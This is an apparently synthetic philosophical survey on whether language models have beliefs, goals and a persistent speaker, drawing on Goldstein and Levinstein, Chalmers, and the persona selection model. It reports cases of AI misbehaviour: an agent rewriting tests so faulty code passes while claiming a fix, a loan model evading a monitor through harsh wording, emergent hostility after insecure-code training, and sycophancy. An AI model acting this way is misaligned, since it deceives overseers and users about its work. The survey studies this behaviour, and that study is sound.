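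Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker, who explains belief and desire together, as a pair of dispositions. Someone who desires something tends to do what would bring it about if her beliefs were true. Someone who believes something tends to do what would satisfy her desires if that belief and her others were true. For example, a man might run to platform 4 because he wants to catch the Leeds train and believes that it leaves from there. If it leaves from platform 9, he will miss it, but the explanation still holds, since running to platform 4 would have worked if he had been right. Neither state explains an action alone, because he might also run to platform 4 if he wanted to avoid the Leeds train and believed that it left from platform 9.

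On this account, a belief requires a disposition to act on information as well as the information itself. A printed timetable lists the right platform but has no beliefs about it, because it has no disposition to act.

### One repair, described twice

A shop's website charges sales tax twice on discounted orders, and the owner asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent searches the files, writes a short plan and changes the function that applies discounts. It runs the shop's tests, and one fails. It reads the error message and writes that a later step must be adding the tax again. It then undoes its first change, edits a different file and reruns the tests, which now pass.

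One description of this run mentions only tokens. At each step the network gave every token a probability, and the software drew one. Leaving aside the text that the tools sent back along the way, the probability of the whole run is

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where $x$ is the owner's request and $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the tokens that the agent wrote. As an account of how the text came about, this may leave nothing out. But to calculate how likely the agent is to succeed, we would have to add up the probabilities of all the runs that end in success. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible runs of just 1,000 tokens. We could let the agent try a few hundred times and count the successes, but we would have to start again whenever the task changed.

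In the other description, the agent wants the site to charge the tax once. It first believes that the discount function is at fault, then reads the error message and believes that a later step is. This description also predicts what the agent will do in situations nobody has tried. If the owner renames the file, the agent will look for it. If she removes the tests, it will find another way to check its work, and if she explains that the second charge is a local levy, it will stop. People can make these predictions without seeing the model's weights, and can make them about a different model too. The description is more than a figure of speech because its predictions can turn out false.

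A sceptic might say that the agent merely continues the text as a competent programmer would. That predicts much the same behaviour, but to work out what a competent programmer would write next, we have to ask what she wants and what she thinks has gone wrong. So the sceptic also relies on beliefs and desires, and disputes only whose they are. David Chalmers calls states that pass the interpretationist's test "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether they are real beliefs.

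### Three doubts about agents

Goldstein and Levinstein regard coding agents as striking new evidence for interpretationism. These agents act mainly by producing text, but that matters little, since a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires. But Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution.

The agent's goals come from the user's prompt, so the desires we attribute to it may be just a copy of its instructions. This should trouble an interpretationist less than it troubles Shea, because Stalnaker's definition doesn't specify where a disposition must come from. "The agent wants the site to charge the tax once" also adds something to "the owner asked for this", and it would be a serious problem if it didn't. The owner's request didn't mention the second file or the need to undo the first change, and the attributed desire helps to explain why the agent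 dealt with both.

Another doubt is that each session starts from nothing, so the agent never forms lasting beliefs. Memory features now reduce this problem, but an argument from the philosopher Grace Helton raises a deeper one. She argues that anyone who has a belief must be able to change it in the face of strong contrary evidence, because they ought to change it and people ought to do only what they are able to do. A deployed model's weights are frozen, so it may seem unable to change any belief. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models learn within a conversation. GPT-3, for example, often answers better after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. They conclude that a model could have short-lived beliefs that respond to evidence, even if the information in its weights does not.

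This answer is good enough for the coding agent, which needs its belief about the tax for only an hour. It gives less support to a promise, because someone who keeps a promise normally relies on a state that both lasts and responds to reasons. A language model's states that respond to reasons disappear with the context unless something carries them over, and its lasting states don't respond to reasons.

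The remaining doubt is that pretraining, post-training, the operator's instructions and the user's request all shape an agent's behaviour, with no clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Raphaël Millière, who argued in 2025 that current alignment methods are shallow. On this view, post-training gives a model tendencies that depend on the wording of a prompt, but does not make it deliberate about what it ought to do. A model trained this way might refuse to write a fraudulent email and then write the same email for "a scene in a novel", without weighing the harm in either case.

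Having several sources of motivation isn't itself a defect, since a nurse's conduct also reflects her upbringing, her training and her hospital's rules. The important question is how the system settles conflicts between them. Researchers could change the wording of a request while keeping the likely harm the same, and then change the harm while keeping the wording nearly the same. If refusals follow the wording rather than the harm, Millière's description fits. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that some existing models reason carefully about which requests to refuse, while others have merely learned a trigger. Shallowness therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and better training might reduce it.

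### Instability

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. The best evidence that a system has a goal is that it reaches the same end by different means as circumstances change. If a slight rewording of the request changes the end itself, there may be no goal to attribute.

It can be hard to tell instability from intelligent adjustment. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other player, the responder, refuses, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT running on GPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the responder. With GPT-4 the offers stayed the same, but the model asked for less as responder if it had previously made the offers. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can use game theory to deal with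 other agents. But a model that reacted to whatever text came earlier might also change its offers. One check would be to put irrelevant text, such as a recipe, before the game and see whether the offers change just as much. Goldstein and Levinstein call for research into how strategies in games change with the prompt.

They suggest two ways to answer the threat, one of which is to say that each conversation produces a separate agent. If a model writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday, the chess player has no interest in poetry but does want to win, and that desire explains its moves. Likewise, the assistant whose forecast for the product launch changed overnight would be two forecasters who disagree. But this doesn't help with the two forecasts that it gave in the same conversation, which added up to more than 100%. An interpretationist also can't say that a new agent appears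 whenever the behaviour changes, because then no behaviour would ever count as unstable. We have to decide where each agent begins and ends before we can ask whether a single set of beliefs and desires explains what it does.

The other answer is that a model's statements are unstable but its goals and beliefs are not. A model might have one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and tell different users different things to achieve it. Its contradictions would then be evidence that it sometimes says things it doesn't believe, which is compatible with having stable beliefs.

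This hypothesis is testable because it predicts that answers will change with what the user seems to want to hear, but not with wording alone. The medical and mathematical tests in which models sometimes gave up correct answers after the user disagreed fit this prediction well. The overnight change in the launch forecast does not fit, since the manager had shown no preference, and neither does a refusal that annoys the user. We could broaden the goal to cover these cases, perhaps by saying that the model thinks users like some resistance, but if the goal fits every possible reply, we can't use it to predict which reply the model will give.

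The hypothesis, if true, would be a reason not to trust a model. If the assistant's one lasting goal is to please the novelist, it tells her "I will never flatter you" because she would like to hear it.

### From answering a question to having goals

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that so much caution is misplaced. They argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, and they start from things that anyone can observe. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it tells us that it is Paris. If we ask for help with a weekend there, it makes suggestions. They then reach beliefs and goals by steps that we take for granted with people:

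- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things also believes them.
- To answer a question is to perform an action.
- Anything that performs actions has intentions, and anything that has intentions has goals.

This view resembles interpretationism, but Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour as evidence of beliefs and do not define beliefs by it. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility of an innocent explanation doesn't make us less confident. Similarly, imagining a mindless system that talks like ChatGPT doesn't show that ChatGPT is mindless.

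Critics such as Keshet might say that answering a question requires intrinsic intentionality and that a language model has none, so it can't answer questions. The standard reply from those who think behaviour is enough is that ChatGPT obviously answers questions, so if answering requires intrinsic intentionality, ChatGPT has it. Both arguments are logically valid. Choosing between them depends on whether we are more confident that ChatGPT answers questions, in the full sense, or that it lacks intrinsic intentionality.

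Cappelen and Dever support the observation by saying that people are well over 99% reliable at telling things with minds from things without. We don't take refrigerators for people, and ELIZA, an early chatbot that followed simple rules, fooled people only briefly. But we built up that record when only people could hold a long conversation. Shevlin's objection to models' reports of their feelings also applies to many other signs of a mind, which a model could pick up from human writing without having a mind. The argument works best where a sign is hard to produce without the ability it indicates. A correct solution to a new mathematical problem is good evidence that the model can solve such problems. When Cappelen and Dever asked Claude what it wanted, it said it wanted to understand and to correct its mistakes, but that answer is much weaker evidence that it wanted anything.

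The steps from answering questions to having goals also rely on experience with people, whose mental states normally occur together. Cappelen and Dever find it arbitrary to accept that a model answers questions about geography but deny that it knows any geography, and they are probably right. However, a person who says what she will do tomorrow can usually remember it the next day, while a model without a memory feature can't. Inferring a lasting intention from a stated one therefore requires separate evidence.

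They also suggest where a model's aims could come from. Training keeps weights that score well and changes those that score badly, much as natural selection favoured hearts that circulated blood, so both processes can create aims. But a heart doesn't want to circulate blood, so the comparison explains only how parts of a model could acquire functions. The case for desires still rests on the observations.

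### When goals and beliefs are both unknown

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind needed clear examples of deceptive models to test methods of detecting deception. They take an interpretationist view of belief and think that knowing any two of beliefs, desires and actions helps us work out the third. With animals, we can usually guess the desires, such as food or escape, and infer the beliefs from what the animal does. With language models, we are often unsure of both the desires and the beliefs.

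Agents with different beliefs and goals can make the same choices. Suppose a coding agent can run a slow set of tests before it finishes, which takes 1 unit of effort. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden bug, and a bug matters to it as much as 20 units of effort, then skipping the tests has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, so it runs them. A second agent that thinks a bug is more likely (40%) but cares less about it (5 units) has the same expected loss, 0.4 × 5 = 2, and also runs them. The two agents would make the same choice however much effort the tests took.

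To tell the two agents apart, we have to establish either the belief or the desire independently. If we plant a bug that the agent can't miss, we know what it believes. We can then measure how much work it will do to remove the bug. One agent will do up to 20 units and the other up to 5. So behaviour can separate them, but only if we design the right experiment.

Real cases are harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications under a scoring rule that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. Perhaps it was trying to deceive the monitor, or perhaps it had acquired a habit of harsh wording without understanding why this raised its score. We could test this by telling the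 model that the monitor now looks for harsh wording. It should change its tactics if it was trying to evade the monitor, but would probably carry on if the wording was a habit.

Such experiments are difficult to interpret when they rely on ordinary conversation. If we change the situation that a prompt describes, the model may change its beliefs, or it may start playing a part. And when a chatbot contradicts itself, it has taken no other action that would show which statement it believes. Smith and colleagues therefore see some promise in studying agents that use tools. If an agent reports that it has fixed a bug but has instead rewritten the test so that the faulty program passes, its action contradicts its report. They warn, however, that such episodes have more possible explanations than the results of a controlled experiment.

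Some uncertainty about beliefs is harmless. When a man says he left his keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. The uncertainty about the loan model is more serious because the two explanations of its behaviour lead to different predictions once the monitor changes.

### Looking inside the model

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, try to identify beliefs and desires more directly. They hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Judged only by its conversation, the machine has beliefs about many things. A representationalist can deny this, because the table contains stored replies and no states that represent the world and guide what the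 machine says. Language models aren't literally lookup tables. Millière and Buckner point out that the models produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

The stochastic parrots argument, which takes its name from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, denies that language models represent the world at all. As Goldstein and Levinstein put it, the argument is that training rewards a model only for predicting the next word, so the model reproduces patterns in text with no grasp of what the text is about. They make four replies:

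- People also learn a great deal by picking up patterns, so the argument would threaten human understanding too.
- Representing the world may be a means of predicting text, since some grasp of physics makes a physics textbook easier to predict.
- Models can do things that nobody specifically trained them to do, such as learning a new task from a few examples.
- Researchers have found representations inside trained models.

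The last reply is the strongest. The others make it plausible that a text predictor could represent the world, but only examining actual models can show that any of them do.

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a probe, a small separate program, to classify each square as black, white or empty using only the network's internal activity. It was wrong 1.7% of the time. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so they also altered the internal activity to match a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. The training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, yet the model did equally well on those games.

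Later research suggested, however, that Othello-GPT relies partly on many narrow rules, and Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that this may make its behaviour look less like a mind's. They also cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It first memorised the sums in its training data, then developed a general method, and finally discarded what it had memorised.

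Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust internal representations, but not that models have beliefs. If a representation guides behaviour under one prompt and not under another, it may not play the role that a belief should, so instability is a problem for representationalists too. Goldstein and Levinstein still expect representationalists to have an easier time, because researchers have "perfect internal access" to a language model but not to a human brain. In the slow-tests example, a researcher who could read off the probability the agent gave to a bug would know its belief and could work out how much it cared.

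### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that researchers can interpret a model from its internals alone. Their main example is the search for a model's beliefs using probes trained to tell true sentences from false ones. Some early probes did worse than chance on negations of their training sentences. According to Millière and Buckner, these probes had probably learned to detect something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple affirmative sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. Later probes have done better, especially on larger models.

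Friedman and Duede argue that even a good probe might be detecting acceptance rather than belief. Accepting a statement means treating it as true for some practical purpose. A barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs follow the evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance can change with what is at stake. A coding agent might treat "these tests are reliable" as true when it repairs a hobby website, but refuse to rely on it when the program controls a hospital ventilator. If the evidence was the same both times, the agent had accepted the statement without believing it. To discover this, researchers would have to vary the stakes and watch what the agent did.

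Evidence about intentions is just as hard to interpret in isolation. Researchers have found that a model writing a rhyming couplet activates possible rhyme words before it writes the line that leads to them. Words it doesn't end up using can also influence the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this as evidence against the idea that the model has committed to a word, as a person with an intention would. But Friedman and Duede point out that people often carry out a plan while keeping a fallback open. Whether the model is doing something similar depends on how it behaves when its first plan fails.

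They take their general lesson from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in the electric field they produce. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals applied across the whole body, until they watched the fish hunt and learned that prey produce much narrower signals. Tests with these narrower signals then revealed a filtering mechanism the researchers would otherwise have missed.

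Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that finding a mechanism inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. If part of a network responds most strongly to pixels that look to us like a dog's snout, we are the ones who call it a snout detector. This is a fair objection to labels based only on appearance. It has less force against the Othello experiment, in which the researchers changed the state they had labelled and the model's moves changed as they should if the label was right. But that check was a test of behaviour, which supports Friedman and Duede's more moderate position.

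Friedman and Duede recommend that researchers start with behaviour and vary the conditions widely, including the prompt, the tools, the training and the length of the conversation. In one study they describe, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for their opinions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then gave them a related choice, such as disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models debated the issue or read about it at length, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede accept that a result from one kind of conversation may not hold in another. To find out whether "I will never flatter you" describes a stable disposition, a researcher would have to test the model in both new and long conversations, and with weak chapters from people who have explained how much the book means to them.

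## The view that the agent is the character or the conversation

If a chatbot says "I will never flatter you", testing whether this holds in a new conversation means assuming that the same speaker is present in both conversations. This is rarely in doubt with people, but "the assistant" could mean the trained network, a copy of it running in a data centre, a single conversation, or the personality that seems to be replying. Some philosophers and AI researchers think the question "Does the model have goals?" is about the wrong thing. They deny that the network has goals, or leave this open, and look for the agent in the conversation or the character.

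### A chess player and a poet

Suppose a model takes part in two conversations. In one, it plays chess and guards its queen. In the other, a user asks for a ballad about a chess match with a sad ending, and the model has the hero throw away his queen on the last move. Neither a goal of winning at chess nor a goal of writing moving verse would explain what the model does in both conversations. A goal of doing whatever the conversation calls for would fit both, but we couldn't use it to predict anything without first reading the conversation.

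Goldstein and Levinstein suggest treating each conversation as a separate agent, because each is easy to explain on its own. The boy's chess opponent wants to win and believes that his bishop threatens its knight, while the poet in the woman's conversation wants a sad ending.

One conversation can also contain both tasks. Suppose the boy resigns and asks for a limerick about his terrible opening. We wouldn't normally say that a second agent has arrived, because a person can also stop playing chess and write a limerick. The game and the limerick are connected by the record of the conversation, which includes the opening, and by the personality that teases the boy in both. These two connections don't always occur together. The same personality appears in millions of conversations that share no record, and a single conversation can switch personalities.

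### Four candidates for the speaker

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the possible speakers, most of which come from a list in the philosopher David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. The table applies four of them to the novelist's assistant.

| Candidate | How long it lasts | Can it contradict itself? | Could she hold it to a promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
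| The trained weights | Until the developer retrains or retires them | Constantly, if we credit them with everything they produce | Not on the basis of one conversation, which leaves them unchanged |
| A running copy on a machine | Until the operator stops it | Constantly, since it serves many users at once | Hardly, since a different copy may write the next reply |
| The conversation with its memory | As long as someone keeps the record and continues it | Yes, with both statements in front of it | Yes while the conversation lasts, and afterwards if a memory feature carries the promise over |
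| The character | As long as training or prompts keep producing it | Yes, in separate conversations, without any sign that it has | Perhaps, since it is there again on Tuesday, but it has forgotten Monday |

Chalmers rejects the weights as the agent partly because they are abstract. They are numbers that could exist without anyone running them, and they stay the same during a conversation. They also produce such different behaviour in different contexts, as with the chess player and the poet, that no single description of beliefs and desires fits them.

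A running copy is a physical thing, but it doesn't correspond to what the user is talking to. Successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in New York, Texas and California, each of which is handling many other conversations at the same time. Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a chain of running copies in which each takes over the record of the conversation from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts Chalmers's comparison of the thread to the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers around the world maintain the cart together, so no single machine contains it. Customers can still put things in it and find them there later, and nobody concludes that the cart is unreal.

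The comparison with a cart shows that a thing can exist without being in one place, but not that the thing has a mind, since a cart only has to store a list.

### Simulators and role play

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described a pretrained model as a simulator, which can continue a text in the voice of a character, such as a physician or a Shakespearean villain, without being that character. According to *Janus Simulators*, an essay on the idea, a model is still a simulator after training on human ratings. If raters punish it for simulating bad characters, it learns to simulate good ones, and eventually it always simulates the same helpful assistant.

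Murray Shanahan and two colleagues gave the idea its best-known form in 2023. They compared a chatbot to an actor in an improvised play, whose character takes shape as the scene goes on. Early in a conversation, many characters fit the text so far, and the model keeps all of them available, in what Shanahan and colleagues called a "superposition of simulacra". *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* recommends a game of twenty questions as the best way to understand this. The chatbot needn't have picked an object before it answers questions about one, just as it has no number stored when we ask it to think of a secret number. Suppose it has told us that the object is metal and fits in a pocket. If we ask it to reveal the object, it might say "a key". If we go back one step and ask again, it might say "a coin", which fits its earlier answers just as well.

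A promise could be open in the same way. A candid assistant would say "I will never flatter you," and so would a smooth-talking one. If the conversation so far fits both, there may be no fact yet about which one the novelist is talking to.

Role play lets us use psychological words without applying them to the network. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, explain this with Shanahan and colleagues' example of a chatbot prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth. On this account, the character intends to deceive the customers, but the network has no intentions, because it is "role play all the way down", with no actor behind the character. The customers still lose their money. Shanahan and colleagues similarly warned that a chatbot role-playing an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a person in serious danger.

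The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2025 that the makers of the first AI assistants had left the assistant character badly underspecified. When developers first asked a model to continue the words of a helpful AI, its training text contained no such AI to imitate. An instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest specifies little about what such a character would care about or find funny, so the model had to fill in the rest. Later models had more to copy, because their training text included what people had written about chatbots.

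### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) turned these ideas into a more definite hypothesis. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. If so, we can predict what the product will do mainly by asking what the Assistant would do. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do to characters in a story.

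Their best evidence comes from training with unexpected effects. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. In up to half of its answers to test questions on unrelated subjects, the model then expressed hostility to humans or gave dangerous advice. Models trained on secure code did neither. This is hard to explain if the model learned only a coding habit. According to the persona selection model, training makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would have written the examples, and someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably malicious in other ways too.

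The explanation also correctly predicts that the wider hostility disappears when the user's message in each training example asks for insecure code. The code is the same, but writing it is no longer a sign of malice. Marks and colleagues compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that controls much of this hostile behaviour. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The training therefore seems to have strengthened a type of character that the model had already learned.

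The Assistant also seems to borrow from fiction, as nostalgebraist's argument would lead us to expect. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. This is the standard example of a disastrous goal in writing about AI, and Claude's post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded it. The model apparently filled in the most familiar secret for an AI character. Anthropic now describes the character it wants at length in a document called Claude's constitution, and Marks and colleagues see this partly as an attempt to create a better type of character for the model to draw on. A detailed description leaves less for the model to invent, but Anthropic still has to check whether training produces the character it describes.

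Some behaviour doesn't seem to fit any character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to combine two ideas of the Assistant, one who answers "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and one who knows arithmetic, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. This may be right, but if every lapse can be explained this way, it is hard to say what would count against the hypothesis. The insecure-code experiments are much better evidence for it, because there it predicted a result that might not have occurred.

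### What might be behind the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in the system. They compare several possibilities:

- **The shoggoth.** The network is an alien agent, named after a monster in horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.
- **The operating system.** The network only runs the simulation, and has no more designs on the Assistant than the laws of physics have on us.
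- **The router.** A simple mechanism chooses which character speaks, and the choice can serve an end that none of the characters has.
- **The actor.** Another humanlike character is playing the Assistant, and may or may not play it faithfully.
- **The author or story.** The Assistant is sincere, but belongs to a story in which it will go wrong, like the teacher who becomes a drug dealer in *Breaking Bad*.

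The router is perhaps the most troubling of these for someone who wants to rely on an assistant's words. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob truthfully says he doesn't know who won, and Alice is never asked. The user is still deceived, even though neither character lies and a test of each one's honesty would find nothing wrong.

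The evidence on these possibilities is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. An agent with lasting goals of its own might be expected to show some sign of them here, so this is weak evidence against the shoggoth.

A coin-flipping experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that the network is a neutral simulator. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message that said heads would mean a dice problem and tails would mean a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while the model before post-training was usually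 close to even. Perhaps the network has adopted the Assistant's preferences as its own, or perhaps the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the network writes, including other people's lines. In either case, post-training has changed how the network writes characters other than the Assistant.

### Illusion or real pattern

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that a lasting speaker of any kind is an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his example of a conversation whose steps take place in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas. Only a written record continues from one step to the next. When one doctor takes over from another using the clinical notes, the notes don't make the two doctors one person.

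Keeling and Street reply that two copies of the same model are more alike than two doctors. A second doctor with all of the first one's memories and habits might well count as continuing the same mind. Beckmann and Butlin add that more than a written record connects the steps. As a model reads or writes each token, it stores internal results that it can consult when it produces later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction that follows 100 earlier tokens draws on

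$$8 \times 80 \times 100 = 64{,}000$$

separate links to them, because each of the 80 layers has 8 channels to each earlier token. Each link carries 128 numbers.

Some of this information works like an intention, such as the rhyme words a model activates in advance. In one couplet, Claude was going to write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Suppose the conversation moves to another machine after the words "His hunger". If the new machine runs the same model, it can rebuild almost the same internal state from the text, including the plan to end on "rabbit". A different model would form its own plan, and might write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit." Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a new mind takes over when the model changes, whereas on Chalmers's view the thread continues. This disagreement matters less for promises than for unspoken plans, because a promise such as "I will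 never flatter you" is in the text. The second model reads it too, but may not act on it.

Keeling and Street go further and argue that the character is real whichever machines and models produce it. They rely on Dennett's idea of a real pattern, one that lets us describe or predict something more efficiently than by listing every detail. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball and names it Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two men would have no reason to agree about what Wilson wanted, because the ball does nothing that could prove either of them wrong. But if two users disagree about whether a chatbot's character will help with a tax dodge, they can ask it, and the one who was wrong can learn something about the character.

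This test is too easy to pass to settle the matter alone, as Keeling and Street recognise. They describe a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum predicts the Queen's next move from her love of order at court, and he is often right, but nobody thinks the Queen and the bard have minds of their own. Roberta's beliefs about the Queen and her wish to keep the game going explain everything that the Queen's supposed mind explains, and also why Roberta sometimes stops to argue about the rules.

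So the argument for the character depends on there being no actor behind it, as Roberta is behind the Queen. Keeling and Street think that the network has no unified psychology of its own, and they cite its odd behaviour outside conversations. If an actor or a shoggoth were behind the Assistant, then by their own reasoning the Assistant would have no more of a mind than the Queen. They also exclude thin characters. When a user types "You are a pirate" and the model replies in pirate talk, the instruction is enough to explain the reply, without attributing a pirate's beliefs to the character.

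*Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) treats conversation as an activity that is real if its participants address each other, respond, object and change what is at issue, whatever they are like inside. On this account, the novelist really did have a conversation on Monday. That seems true, but she still doesn't know who, if anyone, committed to anything in it.

### Are quasi-beliefs worth having?

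Chalmers uses the neutral prefix "quasi-" for desires as well as beliefs, and calls the thread a quasi-agent. He accepts that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-belief about the shape of the flat and a quasi-desire to cover the floor. A sceptic can reasonably ask what we have learned about ChatGPT if the same description fits a vacuum cleaner. The sceptic can add that one instruction to play a villain may reverse everything the assistant seemed to believe and want. If so, "quasi-belief" may be just a name for what the model is likely to say in a particular context.

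Part of this objection fails because the term isn't meant to measure how rich a mind is. We can say that the chess player and the vacuum cleaner both have quasi-desires and still describe how they differ. The chess player can change its plan when the boy does something unexpected, and can explain the new plan if he asks. The point about the villain is stronger, but we can use the term to state it. If the assistant's quasi-beliefs reverse on request, they are unstable, and researchers can measure how unstable without first agreeing on what a belief is.

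The term "quasi-belief" is less helpful for questions about obligation than for prediction. Keshet could agree with Cappelen and Dever about every quasi-belief an assistant has and still disagree with them about whether it can owe anyone anything. If we told the novelist that the assistant had made her a quasi-promise, she would know what to expect on Tuesday, but not whether anyone had wronged her if it didn't happen. People can use the term to postpone that question, as long as they don't later treat it as answered.

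### Pretending to be a character and being one

The villain example raises the question of when a system that acts like a character has that character's beliefs and desires. Chalmers distinguishes pretending to be a character from realising it, and Berger and Dung explain the difference by how persistent the character is. Someone who plays Hamlet on Saturday night is pretending, because afterwards he takes the bus home and talks about football. If he behaved as Hamlet would in every situation for the rest of his life, we'd gain nothing by calling it a performance. The villain is a pretence because it disappears when the user says "stop". A system that kept returning to the assistant character, whatever anyone said to it, would have at least that character's quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

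Training has made the Assistant the default character, but models don't always stay in it. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each. In all three models, the biggest difference between the roles was similar, running from figures such as teachers and librarians, close to the normal assistant, to figures such as ghosts and demons. The models stayed near the assistant's end while they helped with coding and writing, but tended to drift away from it in emotional or philosophical conversations.

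Staying in character wouldn't guarantee honest comments either. Chen and colleagues found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, humour and apathy. An assistant could be helpful and recognisable every day and still be a flatterer, if training made that part of its character. It might also deny being one, as flatterers usually do, so a stable character is useful to the novelist only if what it says about itself is true.

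Some evidence suggests that a model's likes and dislikes belong to whichever character is active. Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. When the model was the ordinary assistant, this direction responded strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email, but when the model took on an evil character, it responded strongly to phishing. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar shift in which claims the model treats as true. Berger and Dung argue that if every candidate for a belief or desire changes with the character in this way, the network probably has no beliefs or desires of its own. A state that guided behaviour and stayed the same under every character would be evidence that it does have them.

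Berger and Dung also propose a behavioral test. If the car salesman lies more as the commission rises, and lies just as much when nothing in the prompt suggests a story about a crooked dealer, the lies look like a means to an end. If the lies depend mostly on whether the prompt reads like such a story, role play is the better explanation. The test can't be decisive, because a well-played crook would also lie more for a higher commission. But if the crooked behavior persists through every change of prompt, Berger and Dung think that anyone who still calls it role play should explain how playing a crook in this way differs from being one.

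### When the character changes halfway

Suppose the assistant promises at the start of a long conversation never to flatter the novelist, and two hours later calls a weak chapter a triumph. Keeling and Street distinguish two ways this could happen. If the character drifted, growing a little warmer with each exchange, it is still the same character, much as an adult is the same person as the child she used to be. If somebody pasted in a jailbreak, a message written to make a model drop its usual behaviour, the change may be so abrupt that a new character has replaced the old one. They compare this to sudden brain damage that alters someone's personality, and leave open how much continuity remains.

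If the speaker is the character, the drifting assistant broke its promise, but the jailbroken one may never have made one. This is an odd result for the novelist, who can scroll up and see the promise in the same window. The answer is simpler if the speaker is Chalmers's thread, because the same thread made the promise and later flattered her, however suddenly it changed.

The answer about the next day is worse if the agent is the thread. If the novelist opens a new conversation without a memory feature, she is talking to a new thread, which promised nothing. Beckmann and Butlin defend two further possibilities. The agent could be the character within a single conversation, in which case it also ends when the conversation does. Or it could be the character wherever a particular model adopts it. The assistant she meets on Tuesday would then be the one that made the promise on Monday, though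 it would not remember making it.

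## Whether models have consistent preferences and lasting goals

We can ask how consistent the speaker's choices are in a conversation, whether that speaker is the network, the thread or the character. The answer matters most to interpretationists, but it also matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model. Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a language model's choices are bound to conflict because of the way it produces them. Other researchers have tested models on large numbers of choices, and their results seem at first to contradict one another.

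### The likeliest answer and the best action

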